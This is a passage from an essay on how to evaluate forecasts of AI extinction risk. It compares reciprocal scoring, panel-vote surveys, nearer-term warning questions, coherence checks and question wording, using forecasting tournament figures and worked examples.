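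People with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088 percent among the top fifth of superforecasters, compared with 0.38 percent among all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of experts, a group of only five people, it was 0.24 percent, compared with 3 percent among all experts. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were.

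Superforecasters' better reciprocal scores may not mean that the lower estimates are more accurate, although Hadshar's post mentions some evidence that these scores are associated with short-range accuracy. Superforecasters beat experts only at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups did equally well at predicting experts. This advantage may only reflect that superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years.

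Reciprocal scoring fails when the panel shares a mistaken assumption. If the organisers had used it for the question about Mathematical Olympiad gold, anyone who predicted the superforecasters' 2.3 percent would have earned a perfect score. A participant who foresaw the jump and expected colleagues to foresee it too would have scored badly. Someone who foresaw it and knew that the others did not could still have scored well, but would have earned no credit for being right.

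The LEAP survey describes slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asks what share of panellists will say in December 2030 that each scenario best matches reality. The institute that runs the survey first reported the answers as probabilities, saying that experts gave a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. After readers objected, it corrected the wording to say that the average expert expects 23 percent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

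Two experts can expect the same average share of the panel to choose "rapid" and still disagree widely about whether it will win a majority. One might be sure that 23 percent will choose it, which rules out a majority. Another might see a 23 percent chance that everyone will choose it and a 77 percent chance that nobody will. The second expert also expects an average share of 23 percent, but gives a majority nearly one chance in four.

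This design handles a regime shift better than reciprocal scoring does, because the panellists vote after seeing what happened. It rewards predicting their judgement, so it can still go wrong if they misread events in the same way, if the panel's membership changes, or if progress is rapid in some ways and slow in others. It cannot score forecasts of extinction, because no one would be left to vote. A related option is to ask forecasters what a panel's risk estimate will be in a year. This rewards anticipating how the panel will react to news, and forecasts are still scored against the panel's estimate if it reacts to the wrong news.

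### Nearer-term questions

Another approach is to look for events that would resolve within a few years and change people's estimates of the long-run risk. Suppose a concerned forecaster and a sceptic consider whether an AI system will operate outside its developer's control for a month by 2028. Each gives a probability for this warning and an estimate of extinction risk in either case:

| | Chance of the warning | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Overall risk |
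|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 20% | 11% | 1% | 3% |
| Sceptic | 5% | 4.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

If the warning happens, the likelihood ratio favours the concerned forecaster by 4 to 1. The sceptic then raises their risk estimate from 0.4 to 4.2 percent, following a rule stated in advance, and the gap between the two forecasters' estimates shrinks from a factor of 7.5 to 2.6. If the warning doesn't happen, the ratio favours the sceptic by 1.19 to 1. Whether the warning happens scores only the forecasts in the first column, and nothing tests whether the risk after a warning is 11 percent or 4.2 percent.

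Such questions test foresight about the steps that people expect to lead to disaster. They are useful only where the two camps expect different outcomes. The tournament's camps mostly agreed on the 45 indicators, which shows that questions that divide them are hard to find. Yet estimates of the risk itself can differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project with 22 people in which the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent and the sceptical group at 0.12 percent.

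In a regime shift, disaster may come by a route that no forecasting question covered. A run of reassuring answers to the existing questions would then lower estimates of the risk just before the event. Sempere suspects that AI forecasters often lack the right hypothesis altogether, and points out that even organisations devoted to AI risk failed to foresee the rise of large language models.

A warning can also change the outcome it predicts. If a high estimate leads governments to act and the disaster never comes, the forecast will look wrong even though it may have been right. An evaluator could ask for the risk if nobody acts, but that question can't be resolved once people act. Rewarding accuracy is also difficult, because a prize paid in 2100 is worthless to a forecaster who expects extinction before then and worth little to one who expects AI to make everybody rich.

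### Coherence checks

An evaluator can already check whether a person's probabilities are consistent. The chance of extinction can't exceed the chance of a catastrophe, and the risk by 2050 can't exceed the risk by 2100. The tournament's medians meet both conditions.

The superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100 from AI, nuclear war, biological threats and natural causes add up to 0.47 percent, but their median for extinction from all causes, which the organisers asked about separately, was 1 percent. Taken literally, more than half of the extinction risk would come from causes other than these four. The medians for catastrophe are much more consistent, adding up to 8 percent compared with 9 percent for all causes.

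The follow-up survey allows a further check. If the superforecasters' risk of extinction from AI is 0.225 percent overall and 1 percent given AGI by 2070, the chance of AGI by 2070 can be at most 22.5 percent. Anyone who thinks AGI is more likely than that would need to change at least one of the other two numbers. The limit is somewhat loose because the follow-up asked about extinction from any cause, not just AI. Medians can also conflict even when each participant's answers are consistent, so these checks work best on one person's answers.

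Coherence checks test only whether a forecaster's estimates are consistent with one another. A forecaster who gives every AI risk a probability of zero passes every check, and so does a panel that reasons consistently from a false assumption. If the panel's members all believe that AI progress will soon stall, their estimates for 2030, 2050 and 2100 can be consistent and all be far too low.

### Asking for very small probabilities

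The wording of a question can change the answer by far more than the gap between superforecasters and experts. In the organisers' survey of 912 college graduates, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when respondents answered in percentages. In a follow-up, respondents saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and filled in the blank in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. For extinction from AI, it fell from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million.

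The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it is unclear which change caused the drop. An institute staff member wrote that the size of the effect surprised the organisers, and guessed that experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible because they had firmer views or more practice with probabilities. Nobody had tested this guess. Even an effect a thousand times smaller would change an estimate by a factor of several hundred.

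A scale of familiar risks helps people compare probabilities consistently. Someone who says that extinction is less likely than death by lightning has at least considered what a small number means. But the examples can mislead at a regime shift, because lightning deaths have a long and stable record and a new technology has none. A respondent who ranks AI among them may unknowingly assume that its risk is just as stable. An evaluator could show the examples to only half of a panel and ask both halves the same question. If the medians differ by a factor of a thousand, the evaluator should report the whole range to policymakers.
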